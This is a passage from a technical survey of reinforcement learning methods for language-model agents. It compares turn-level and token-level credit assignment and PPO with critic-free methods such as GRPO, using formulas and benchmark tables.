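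The two levels are closely related. Adding up the token-level surprises within one reply cancels every prediction the critic made inside it, which leaves, with γ = 1,

δ(turn) = V(start of next turn) − V(start of this turn)

plus the reward if the trajectory ends there. If λ is also 1, the two levels differ only in whether the baseline comes from the text so far or from the start of the turn. The choice of level therefore affects bias only when λ or γ is below 1.

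In that case, errors inside a reply can do real harm. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, construct a four-token example. The first token picks a good option worth 0.55 or a bad one worth 0.45, and the other three tokens are fixed. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the reply, but then gets the options the wrong way round, predicting 0.35 after the good one and 0.65 after the bad one. With λ = 0.8 per token, the advantage of picking the good option is

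(0.35 − 0.5) + 0.8³ × (0.55 − 0.35) ≈ −0.05

so training discourages it. The turn-level advantage is 0.55 − 0.5 = +0.05. But the same mistake at the boundary between two turns would mislead a turn-level critic just as badly. The example favours turns only if critics are more reliable at boundaries than in mid-reply.

### ArCHer's two levels

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an influential early design, uses a different algorithm at each level. The upper level is a critic made of two models, V and Q. V scores the conversation before the policy speaks, and Q scores the conversation together with a complete candidate message. Q learns to predict the reward plus the value of the next turn, which comes from a delayed copy of V so that the target changes slowly. V learns to predict the average Q score of messages the current policy would write. This training is off-policy, meaning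 the critic can learn from conversations produced by earlier versions of the policy.

The lower level is a token-by-token policy that learns from fresh samples. Its reward at the end of each message is the critic's estimate of that message's advantage, which replaces the reward model's score used in single-turn RLHF.

Q can help separate the value of offering store credit in the refund conversation from the effect of that customer's reaction. Q scores the offer before the customer answers, so an accurate Q averages over the ways customers might react.

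Zhou and colleagues state on their project page that ArCHer needs a hundredth of the interaction that PPO does. Much of this difference may come from data reuse rather than turn-level credit, because ArCHer's critic reuses old data while PPO discards each batch after a few updates.

Later methods often keep the turn-level critic and drop the rest. A blog post, *Are Value Functions Generalizable?*, describes a simplified version for agents that take 10 to 30 steps on live websites. The critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token before the reply, and trains on the discounted final reward. Every token in the reply then gets the same advantage, the change in the critic's prediction from this turn to the next. The code updates the critic and then recomputes the advantages, so the policy learns from the newest predictions. The drawback, as the theory section explains, is that the baseline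 has already been trained on the outcomes of the actions it is used to evaluate.

### Turn-PPO

In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues moved values, advantages and ratios to the turn all at once. GAE runs over turns, and PPO clips each reply as a whole. They trained Qwen models on WebShop and Sokoban and reported these average rewards:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
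| WebShop, 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, 1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, 1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, 3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, 7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The gains over token-level PPO are large on Sokoban, at 19% and 29%. On WebShop they are 0.01 to 0.03, and without repeated runs they could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which change produced the gains. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed γ and λ fixed at 1, since training diverged at slightly smaller values. Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which give a temporal-difference error five turns ahead 56% of the weight of the current one. Turn-PPO could therefore use some bootstrapping, which token-level PPO could not.

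On Sokoban, Turn-PPO clipped much more often than token-level PPO, because one large shift in probability removes a whole reply from the update. Li and colleagues consider this protective. The extra clipping also makes updates smaller on average, and a tighter clipping limit might have made a token-level run steadier for the same reason.

Li and colleagues tested training settings on WebShop, using the model with long reasoning, and found that small changes to either the policy's or the critic's learning rate could destabilize a run or make it fail. The critic needed a rate about 5 to 10 times the policy's, and they settled on 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the policy. This sensitivity weakens any comparison made at a single pair of rates, including theirs. Moving from tokens to turns changes the size of both networks' gradients, so a rate that suits one version may work poorly for the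 other.

For a fixed number of trajectories, PPO did best when each trajectory came from a different question, which Li and colleagues attribute to the critic generalizing better from varied problems. Dividing a batch into more mini-batches also worked better than making extra passes over it.

### A failed search run

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B with token-level PPO on tasks that require a search engine, and tracked one run as it collapsed.

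At steps 243 and 247, the importance ratios of formatting tokens varied widely. Most of the tokens that PPO clipped were symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search query, and few carried meaning. In one reply from step 247, the model wrote that eating both worsened and improved a symptom. After step 250, the model broke the required format increasingly often. The search tool cannot run a malformed query, so the share of valid tool calls collapsed between about steps 250 and 300. Over the same period, the critic's advantages became highly variable. The gradient then exploded, and the success rate collapsed.

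Li and colleagues conclude that noisy ratios on frequently repeated formatting tokens accumulated until they broke the format. The order of events fits this explanation, but a policy that was already losing the format for another reason would also show extreme ratios on those tokens, so the researchers' interventions are better evidence than the timing.

The first intervention gives all n tokens of a turn one shared ratio, the geometric mean of their separate ratios:

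w = (ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ)^(1/n)

A turn-level ratio can erase token-level credit even though the critic is unchanged and still makes a prediction at every token. Each token's log-probability affects the shared ratio equally, so the gradient gives every token the turn's average advantage, counting clipped tokens as zero. In a two-token turn with advantages of +0.6 and −0.2 and no clipping, both tokens effectively get +0.2.

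With this ratio, the gradient norm fell by several orders of magnitude. Spikes of 1,000 to 2,000 remained, and the success rate dropped sharply when they occurred.

The second intervention, clipping-triggered normalization, shrinks the update when the batch no longer resembles what the current policy would write. Let C be the gradient that the clipped tokens would have contributed. The update becomes

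g / max(‖C‖, 1)

If C has length 50, the gradient is divided by 50, and if C is shorter than 1, the gradient is unchanged. Because this rescaling varies between batches, a badly mismatched batch has less influence than its neighbours. An adaptive optimizer such as AdamW would largely undo the rescaling if it were constant.

The combined method, which the team first called ST-PPO and renamed SO-PPO in October 2026, avoided collapse on two sets of search questions, averaged over three runs. Token-level PPO peaked early on both and then fell far below its best. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions with search, and measured average accuracy on five tests:

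| Method | After half an epoch | Best or final result within one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 baseline | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| SO-PPO | 45.1% | 53.9% |
| SO-GRPO | 50.5% | 55.3% |

SO-PPO was barely ahead at the halfway point, so its advantage came from being able to keep training. The SO-GRPO result in the last row is more relevant to the dispute over turns, because SO-GRPO shares only the normalization step with SO-PPO and still scored higher. It has no critic, gives each trajectory a single advantage and keeps token-level ratios. SO-PPO also remained stable on mathematics problems over three seeds, while PPO with ordinary gradient clipping deteriorated late in training. These results support shrinking updates on mismatched batches more strongly than they support treating turns as actions.

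### CAPO and the length of a turn

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, object that a geometric mean of the token ratios almost never triggers clipping on a long reply, because averaging over many tokens pulls the result towards 1. A plain product triggers it too often. As a compromise, they divide the sum of the log-ratios by the square root of the number of tokens.

To see why, suppose the log-ratios of a reply's n tokens are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the product then has standard deviation σ√n and that of the geometric mean σ/√n, while square-root scaling gives σ at every length. If σ and the clipping limit ε are both 0.001, the share of replies outside the clipping range is:

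| Turn-level ratio | 4 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 62% | 92% |
| Geometric mean | 5% | Almost none |
| Square-root scaling | 32% | 32% |

If the average log-ratio is not zero, square-root scaling magnifies it in long replies. CAPO therefore subtracts the batch average before scaling and adds it back afterwards. During training on WebShop, the variance of the centred sum grew roughly as n^0.9, where n is the number of log-ratios in the sum. This is close to the linear growth expected if the log-ratios were independent.

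CAPO combines this ratio with turn-level values and advantages. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three seeds per method, it beat both PPO and the team's version of ST-PPO:

| Task | PPO | ST-PPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 56.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| ALFWorld, unseen household tasks | 72.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| WebShop, successful purchases | 46.0% | 49.6% | 58.2% |

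Wang and colleagues then compared GAE over tokens with GAE over turns on WebShop, keeping λ at 1. The scores were:

| γ | Over tokens | Over turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 0.99 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

At γ = 1, where only the baseline differs, the turn-level version scores about one point higher, roughly the spread between seeds in the main WebShop results. The larger gaps below γ = 1 come from an uneven comparison. In the token-level run with γ = 0.99, trajectories averaged 248 tokens, so discounting left only about 8% of the final reward at the first token. With the same γ per turn, 96% remained at the first of about five turns. A per-token γ of about 0.9998 would have been a fairer match, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. The table shows that a discount is easier to set per turn, since round numbers such as 0.99 happen to be reasonable there, but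 it does not establish that turn-level predictions are better.

The evidence on ratios has a similar weakness, because Wang and colleagues report a search over clipping limits only for their own ratio, CAPO's. With turn-level credit throughout, the success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks was 74.3% with the product, 84.3% with token ratios, 89.3% with the geometric mean and 92.9% with CAPO's ratio. When they loosened CAPO's ε from 0.001 to 0.1, its success rate fell to 83.6%, slightly below that of token ratios, so the clipping limit evidently matters about as much as the formula.

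### Keeping both levels

A turn-level advantage treats a false sentence and the sound ones around it alike. Ren and colleagues therefore keep some credit at each level. Their method, Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), computes a turn-level advantage with λ = 0.8, which looks ahead about five turns. It then runs GAE again inside each reply with λ = 0.95, stopping at the reply's end, and uses this second result only to move credit between tokens:

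A(token) = A(turn) + β · [ A(local) − average of A(local) over the reply ]

Suppose the turn's advantage is 0.2 and three tokens have local advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. With β = 1, their final advantages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These still average 0.2, so errors in mid-reply can only misplace credit within the turn.

MPO uses the full product of token ratios for each turn. A shared ratio would average away the differences between tokens, as in SO-PPO, so MPO treats the other tokens' ratios as constants when it computes each token's gradient. Chen and colleagues combine the turn and token levels differently, using one critic with two output layers. One layer predicts a value before each reply and the other predicts a value at every token, so their predictions can differ at the same point in the text.

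Ren and colleagues compared MPO with several methods, including SAO, a token-level method that Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, developed for large training runs. These are the single-attempt scores of a 4-billion-parameter search agent on two sets of research questions:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
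| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% |
| MPO with turn-level credit only (β = 0) | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| MPO with token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% |

The full method wins clearly, but its turn-only version barely beats PPO on BrowseComp-Plus and loses to SAO on both tests. Ren and colleagues trained each setting once and used the best checkpoint. Their tests of λ between turns give some idea of the noise. The BrowseComp-Plus score was 47.5% at λ = 0.6, 48.1% at 0.8 and 46.4% at 0.85. Oddly, the score changed more between 0.8 and 0.85 than between 0.6 and 0.8, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The 6.3-point gain from adding token-level credit is less likely to be noise, particularly because β = 0.5 scored in between and values above 1 lowered the score again.

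Part of the motivation for MPO is less convincing. Across 2,048 trajectories, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a trajectory. This is weak evidence that turns are the natural unit, because the trajectories averaged eight turns, and a prediction that rose in a straight line over eight equal turns would have 1 − 1/8², or 98%, of its variation between turns. A better measure is the total squared change from one token to the next, of which turn boundaries produced 9.2%. Boundaries are a tiny fraction of all token positions, so predictions do jump there, but most of the squared change still happened inside replies.

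MPO's results on ratios also conflict with CAPO's. The product over a turn was the worst choice in CAPO's tests but the better of two in MPO's. Ren and colleagues prove that if every token in a turn shares one advantage, token and turn ratios give the same gradient at the first update on a fresh batch. The gradients diverge only as the policy moves away from the one that generated the text, so the number of updates per batch and the clipping limit could reverse the ranking.

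### A result in the other direction

Hou and colleagues tried turn-level values in SAO and found them worse. Their model, with 30 billion parameters, solved competition mathematics problems with the help of Python. One variant defined a turn's value as the average of the critic's predictions over the turn's tokens. The other used only the prediction at the last token. Both gave every token in the turn the same advantage. After 400 training steps, accuracy was:

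| Values | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, average over tokens | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| Turn, last token | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Token | 89.8% | 66.8% |

Hou and colleagues argue that token-level training gives both networks more detailed guidance. A more basic difference is that Turn-PPO and CAPO estimate the value before the policy replies, while Hou and colleagues' variants estimate it from the reply itself. By the last token, the critic's input includes almost everything the policy did in that turn, so subtracting its prediction also subtracts the credit for those actions.

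In the refund conversation, the critic predicted 0.3 before the model arranged the refund, so that turn had an advantage of 0.7. If the critic also saw the message that arranges the refund, it might predict 0.95, and the advantage would shrink to 0.05. With a perfect critic that sees the whole reply, the average advantage of every possible reply is zero, and the policy learns nothing useful. This baseline is invalid because it depends on the action being judged.

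This flaw probably explains part of the result, though perhaps not all of it. Averaging the critic's predictions over the reply includes those made before the decisive words, so it should preserve more of the credit than using only the prediction at the last token. Averaging still did worse, possibly because the two variants also trained the critic on different tokens.

### Why the results conflict

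The experiments differ in what they moved to the turn:

| Method | Critic's predictions | Advantages | Importance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-PPO | Before each turn | Turn | Turn |
| SO-PPO | Every token | Token, but averaged over the turn by the gradient | Turn, geometric mean |
| CAPO | Before each turn | Turn | Turn, square-root scaling |
| MPO | Every token | Turn, adjusted for each token | Turn, product |
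| SAO's turn-level variants | During or at the end of each turn | Turn | Token |

SAO trains while other machines are still generating text, so a single trajectory may come from several versions of the policy. This stale data cannot explain SAO's result on its own, because the token-level and turn-level runs were both trained this way. Staleness matters more for the choice of ratio, since it moves the ratios away from 1.

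Model size is also a weak explanation. Most of the experiments in which turn-level credit did better used models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, while SAO's used one with 30 billion. But MPO beat PPO on BrowseComp-Plus by 7.2 points with its small model and by 5.1 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Size might still matter for purely turn-level credit, which Ren and colleagues tested only on the small model.

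The critic's training is a more plausible cause. Hou and colleagues pretrain their critic on a lot of data and update it twice for every policy update. Skipping mid-sentence predictions should help a poorly trained critic more, because a well-trained one may make useful predictions there. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SAO outperforms both PPO and turn-only MPO, which fits this explanation. A direct test would give a turn-level critic SAO's pretraining and read its values before each reply, but none of these papers does this.

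The length of a turn probably matters as well. In CAPO's best WebShop run, turns averaged 29 tokens and were often little more than a search or a click, so one advantage per turn may be enough. SAO's mathematics agent could write up to 128,000 tokens, and its evaluations allowed up to 50 turns. A trajectory that reached both limits would average about 2,600 tokens per turn, including Python's output. The chance of success can jump in the middle of a turn that long, as in the fresh-rollout tests above. A single advantage for the turn then has the same weakness as GRPO's single advantage for a trajectory, on a smaller scale. In the Turn-PPO experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's gain on WebShop was 0.03 without reasoning and 0.01 with it, a difference in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence. MPO's 6.3-point gain from token-level credit, with a model that reasons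 before each search, is stronger support.

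## Controlled comparisons with methods that have no critic

Turn-PPO, whose critic makes predictions per turn rather than per token, finished runs in which GRPO crashed, but this result at one batch size is weak evidence about whether to use a critic in general. Wei and colleagues ran a much broader test, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the number of trajectories per update, the amount of bootstrapping and the task, and used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO.

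The objective shared by PPO and GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by its importance ratio and drops the token if the ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. PPO computed advantages with length-adaptive GAE, in which a larger α means less bootstrapping. GRPO computed them from groups of up to 16 trajectories per prompt. PPO sampled each prompt only once, so a batch of the same size covered more prompts. The number of updates was fixed within each setting, so a run with four times the batch size used four times the data.

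### Terminal agents

In the setting closest to a long interaction, Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, worked at a command line for up to 64 turns. After 200 updates, its average scores on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, were:

| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

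The starting model scored 18.0. PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at the largest. Between 512 and 2,048 trajectories, GRPO gained 6 points and PPO with α = 1.5 gained nothing. PPO was still learning, though, since its score on 500 held-out training tasks rose from 62.3 to 69.5.

Each entry comes from a single training run, so the standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, cover only variation between repeated evaluations. At 128 trajectories, PPO with α = 0.5 did better on the benchmarks and worse on the held-out tasks than the other PPO setting, and at 512 the reverse was true. Gaps of a few points between individual runs may therefore be chance. PPO beat GRPO on both benchmarks and held-out tasks in all four small-batch comparisons. But the two comparisons at each batch size use the same GRPO run, so one unusually poor GRPO run could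 explain PPO's lead in both.

The critic also had the unusual advantages of seeing the grading tests and the target state of the machine, which the policy did not see, and of being pretrained on 16,000 trajectories from the starting model. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues checked how much the hidden information mattered by training critics without it. At the last token, the critic with the information explained 97% of the variation in returns, and the one without it explained 53%. Near the start of a response the two performed almost identically, and the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems. They did not run this check for the agents, and grading tests may reveal more about a half-finished task than a reference answer does about a half-finished solution.

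Part of PPO's lead may come from training on more tasks rather than from the critic's predictions. With 128 trajectories per update in groups of 16, GRPO trained on 8 tasks per update, or 1,600 over the whole run. PPO drew 25,600, enough to go through the 14,101 training tasks almost twice. Wei and colleagues measured how group size affects a single gradient, and in mathematics GRPO's groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best cosine similarity with the true gradient. This suggests that groups of 16 do little harm to any one update, but the measurement did not include the agents or the benefit of training on more tasks over a whole run.

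### Mathematics

The mathematics runs used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and single-turn answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They had three seeds each and covered a wider range of batch sizes. Average accuracy on five test sets was:

| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
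| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

PPO with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) started ahead of GRPO but finished 1.2 points behind, as expected of a biased estimator. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO stayed level with GRPO.

The setup in the top row puts GRPO at a disadvantage. Each batch of four held two problems with two attempts each, and GRPO learns only from pairs in which one attempt succeeds and the other fails. With a success rate of p, the chance of such a pair is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. On average, GRPO therefore learned nothing from at least half of its pairs, while PPO could learn from every attempt.

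The tie in the bottom rows may also have occurred because 48% is about the most this model could reach by training on these problems for 400 steps, whatever the quality of the gradient. Quadrupling the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 did not improve GRPO's result.

### Gradients in the control tasks

Small simulated control tasks allowed a closer look. In Pendulum the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it makes a two-legged runner move forward. Wei and colleagues fixed the horizon at 5, 25 or 200 actions, gave a single reward at the end and trained five seeds per setting. They count one method as ahead only if its mean score is higher by more than two standard errors. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, or from which PPO was no longer ahead and the two ended tied:

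| Task and horizon | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
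| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tied from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up with PPO when horizons were longer, and it also needed them on the harder task. To find out why, Wei and colleagues used about two million trajectories to estimate the true gradient at fixed checkpoints, then compared both methods' gradients with it.

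In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale was 144 at 5 actions, 1,949 at 25 and 4,032 at 200. In Pendulum it was 13, 447 and 533. The noise scale grew with the horizon, but not in proportion to it. In HalfCheetah, the first fivefold increase in length raised the noise scale more than 13-fold, and the next eightfold increase only doubled it. The growth in Pendulum is harder to interpret because the runs used different batch sizes at each horizon.

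The critic mostly had the expected effect. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient always had lower directional accuracy than GRPO's, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic made the direction worse without reducing the noise, so PPO's gradient estimates were less accurate at any batch size. PPO with α = 0.1 lost more accuracy as training went on. The cosine formula was also accurate. With c and ν measured only at the largest batch, its predictions for smaller batches had a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

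Yet the formula does not fully explain the bottom row of the table. With a noise scale of 4,032, noise should lower GRPO's cosine by only about 3% at a batch size of 65,536 trajectories, so PPO's direction could be only slightly better. PPO's remaining lead may be small, or the two methods' policies may have diverged earlier in training. Bootstrapping does not explain the lead either, because PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

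### GPU-hours

The critic adds computation, so runs with the same batch size can use different amounts of compute. Wei and colleagues estimated how long each run would take on H100 chips, including the time to generate text, train the policy and the critic, and copy new weights to the machines that generate text. For the terminal agents, generating text made up about 80% of GRPO's estimated time.

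PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 trajectories per update scored 33.8 using 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 trajectories and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. At 2,048 trajectories, GRPO was more efficient, matching both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The mathematics runs had a similar pattern. PPO with α = 0.1 was among the most efficient choices at small budgets, and GRPO with 1,024 trajectories reached the highest average score with less computation than any run with a larger batch.

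These totals exclude critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs in a setting shared. Pretraining took about half a GPU-hour in mathematics but about 50 for the agents, so someone training a single agent would need about 141 GPU-hours instead of 91, still 59% less than GRPO's 342. If GRPO's compute is proportional to batch size, 141 GPU-hours would allow about 210 trajectories per update. Interpolating between its scores at 128 and 512 trajectories gives about 30.5, which is 3 points below PPO.

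The totals also exclude the processors that ran the agents' sandboxes. Trajectories had about the same number of turns in every run, so sandbox compute grows with the number of trajectories, and including it would favor small batches even more. The same is true of spending on paid tools or human users. An organization that pays for every conversation has more reason to train a critic than one that can generate attempts cheaply.

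### Earlier comparisons

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using up to four actions per question. They compared PPO at λ = 1 with GRPO in groups of five. Average accuracy over seven question sets was:

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 38.5% |
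| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 32.5% |

GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO on three models and far lower on one. It learned faster at first, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the time PPO's critic takes to warm up, but GRPO's reward later collapsed while PPO stayed stable. When a run diverged, they evaluated its last stable checkpoint, so some of GRPO's scores may come from shorter training.

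A further experiment on the 7B base model, where PPO led by 8 points, suggests that group comparisons, or the instability that came with them, hurt GRPO more than the missing critic did. GRPO's accuracy was 36.3% with three trajectories per prompt instead of five, and 41.0% with one. A single trajectory has no group to average over, so the method becomes REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without a critic. This change removed most of PPO's advantage.

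*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer advantage for PPO on standard control tasks, with 10 seeds per setting. It compared ordinary PPO with GRPO and with versions of PPO that subtracted a batch average, a running average, a random number or nothing. The critic-free versions all performed about equally, and PPO beat them on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

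The comparison handicapped the critic-free methods in two ways. GRPO's baseline works best when all trajectories in a group start from the same state, but these groups mixed episodes with different starts, which is probably why groups of 8 did better than larger ones. PPO also updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the other methods updated only after whole episodes. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a budget of one million steps allowed about 980 rounds of training for PPO and 125 for GRPO. When de Oliveira and colleagues restricted PPO to whole episodes too, it did much worse on HalfCheetah. Much of the critic's value on that task evidently came from allowing updates before an episode ended. Language-model training rarely uses this ability, since updates usually come after the final reward.

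Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on text games with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a critic-free method whose baseline is the average reward of the other trajectories in the group. Agents learned stably with all three methods. This is good evidence that agents can learn such games without a critic, but the methods could still differ greatly in efficiency.

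### One trajectory per prompt without a critic

GRPO training has to wait for the slowest trajectory in each group. Sampling each prompt only once avoids the wait, but Hou and colleagues argue that it requires a good critic to control the noise. Two methods from 2026 sample each prompt once without using a critic.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, subtract the average reward of the whole batch:

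A = r − r̄(batch)

The batch average is a cruder baseline than a group mean. If half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, subtracting the batch average of 0.5 leaves a variance of 0.25, while subtracting each prompt's own rate leaves 0.09. But a batch of 128 trajectories can then cover 128 prompts, instead of 32 prompts with four attempts each.

The batch average and the group mean performed about equally well on mathematics problems with the same data and loss. The batch average scored 0.43 points higher over 30 evaluations, but the group mean scored 0.22 points higher over the last seven. Scores typically moved by 0.8 points between consecutive checkpoints, so neither gap means much.

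The rest of the method keeps training stable. The loss averages over the tokens within each trajectory before averaging over trajectories. Otherwise long failures would outweigh short successes, an imbalance that Ruan and colleagues remove by normalizing over tokens. A filter also discards any trajectory that the current policy has drifted too far from. If the sampling policy gave a token probability p and the current policy gives it q, the drift at that token is

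d = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

When a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the drift d is 0.02, but when it doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, d is only 0.0003, so rare tokens cannot easily trigger the filter. The filter averages d over the trajectory, so having more tokens does not in itself make a trajectory more likely to fail. In one mathematics run, the filter rejected 0.13% of trajectories.

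Changing any of these parts made training worse. When Hu and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates. Applying the filter to single tokens led to collapse near update 1,200. Learning only from successes cut accuracy on mathematics with a Python tool from 36.2% to 9.8%, and the model stopped using the tool. REINFORCE without a baseline also learns only from successes when rewards are 0 and 1, yet it was the best version of GRPO in the *Search-R1* test. The effect of learning only from successes must therefore depend heavily on the task or the other settings.

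The complete method outperformed ordinary GRPO on mathematics with Python, scoring 37.0% against 30.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 67.1% against 60.3% with a 30-billion-parameter model. Most of these gains probably come from the loss and the filter, since the batch average and the group mean performed about equally under a shared loss. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, which allowed up to 50 actions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the complete method succeeded in 96.5% of unseen games. CAPO, which has a turn-level critic, reached 86.6%, but with a smaller model and different training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

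Hu and colleagues did not train a critic under the same conditions, and they grant that a learned one could assign credit better across turns. Their results show that a long agent task can be learned well without a critic. They also suggest comparing PPO with a batch-average method, which Wei and colleagues did not do. With 128 single trajectories, that method would have covered as many terminal tasks as PPO did, so any remaining gap could be attributed to the critic with more confidence.

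SPO++, the method of Ruan and colleagues, replaces the critic with a memory. For each task it keeps a weighted count of past successes, s, and failures, f, and uses

v = s / (s + f)

as the baseline. Each new version of the policy multiplies the weight of older outcomes by 0.875. If a task succeeded one version ago and failed five versions ago, v is 0.875/(0.875 + 0.513), or about 0.63, ignoring the initial estimate. The training program fixes v before it sends out the task, so an outcome cannot affect its own baseline.

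On ALFWorld, SPO++ achieved a much higher average reward over the course of training than the earlier method, SPO, with 0.72 versus 0.53 for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.68 versus 0.52 for a 2-billion-parameter one. On mathematics with Python, the averages were 0.24 and 0.22. The experiments had three to five matched runs per setting, but none included GRPO or a critic, so they do not show how SPO++ compares with either. The ALFWorld runs also suited SPO++'s memory unusually well because they used only 128 tasks for 6,400 trajectories, or about 50 attempts per task. A customer-service model that receives each request only once would have no past record to use.

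### Why comparisons at a single batch size disagree

In Wei and colleagues' mathematics results, whether PPO or GRPO did better depended on α and the number of trajectories per update, so a team that tested only one setting could have found either method ahead without making a mistake. With α = 0.1, PPO led by 1.4 points at 16 trajectories, but GRPO led by 0.5 at 256 and by 2.0 at 1,024. With α = 0.5, PPO led by 0.8 points at 256 trajectories.

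PPO's lead also depended on the task. At 512 trajectories, PPO led by 4.6 to 5.9 points on the terminal tasks. In mathematics its best lead at 256 was 0.8 points, and by 1,024 it had none. Published comparisons have usually tested one batch size in one or two domains. As Wei and colleagues point out, VAPO used 512 trajectories and SAO 128, both in mathematics and coding, and both reported good results for critics. *Search-R1* also used a batch size of 512, on short search tasks and without bootstrapping, and three of its four comparisons were nearly tied. If the 512 counts prompts, GRPO had five times as many trajectories per update as PPO.

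A comparison can also change with the moment at which it stops. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a simplified SAO whose critic had no pretraining. They tested both on competition mathematics, with and without a Python tool:

| Training step | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | GRPO ahead by 9.9 points | GRPO ahead by 6.0 |
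| 500 | GRPO ahead by 1.7 | Critic-based method ahead by 1.4 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them, and it reached zero only at about steps 30 and 36, respectively. This explanation fits the Python task, where the policy was behind from the beginning. It fits the other task less well, because the policy fell behind only after step 50, when explained variance was already positive. To address the slow start, they use GRPO's advantages until the critic's predictions are good enough, then switch to the critic. With that change, the method matched or beat GRPO early in training and reached a higher final score.

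## Studies of dialogue training with simulated users

Few ordinary conversations end in something a program can check, such as a mathematics answer or the final state of a machine, so the reward usually comes from a reward model or from a judge that compares two conversations. Another language model usually plays the user, because people are too slow and expensive for the thousands of conversations in a training run.

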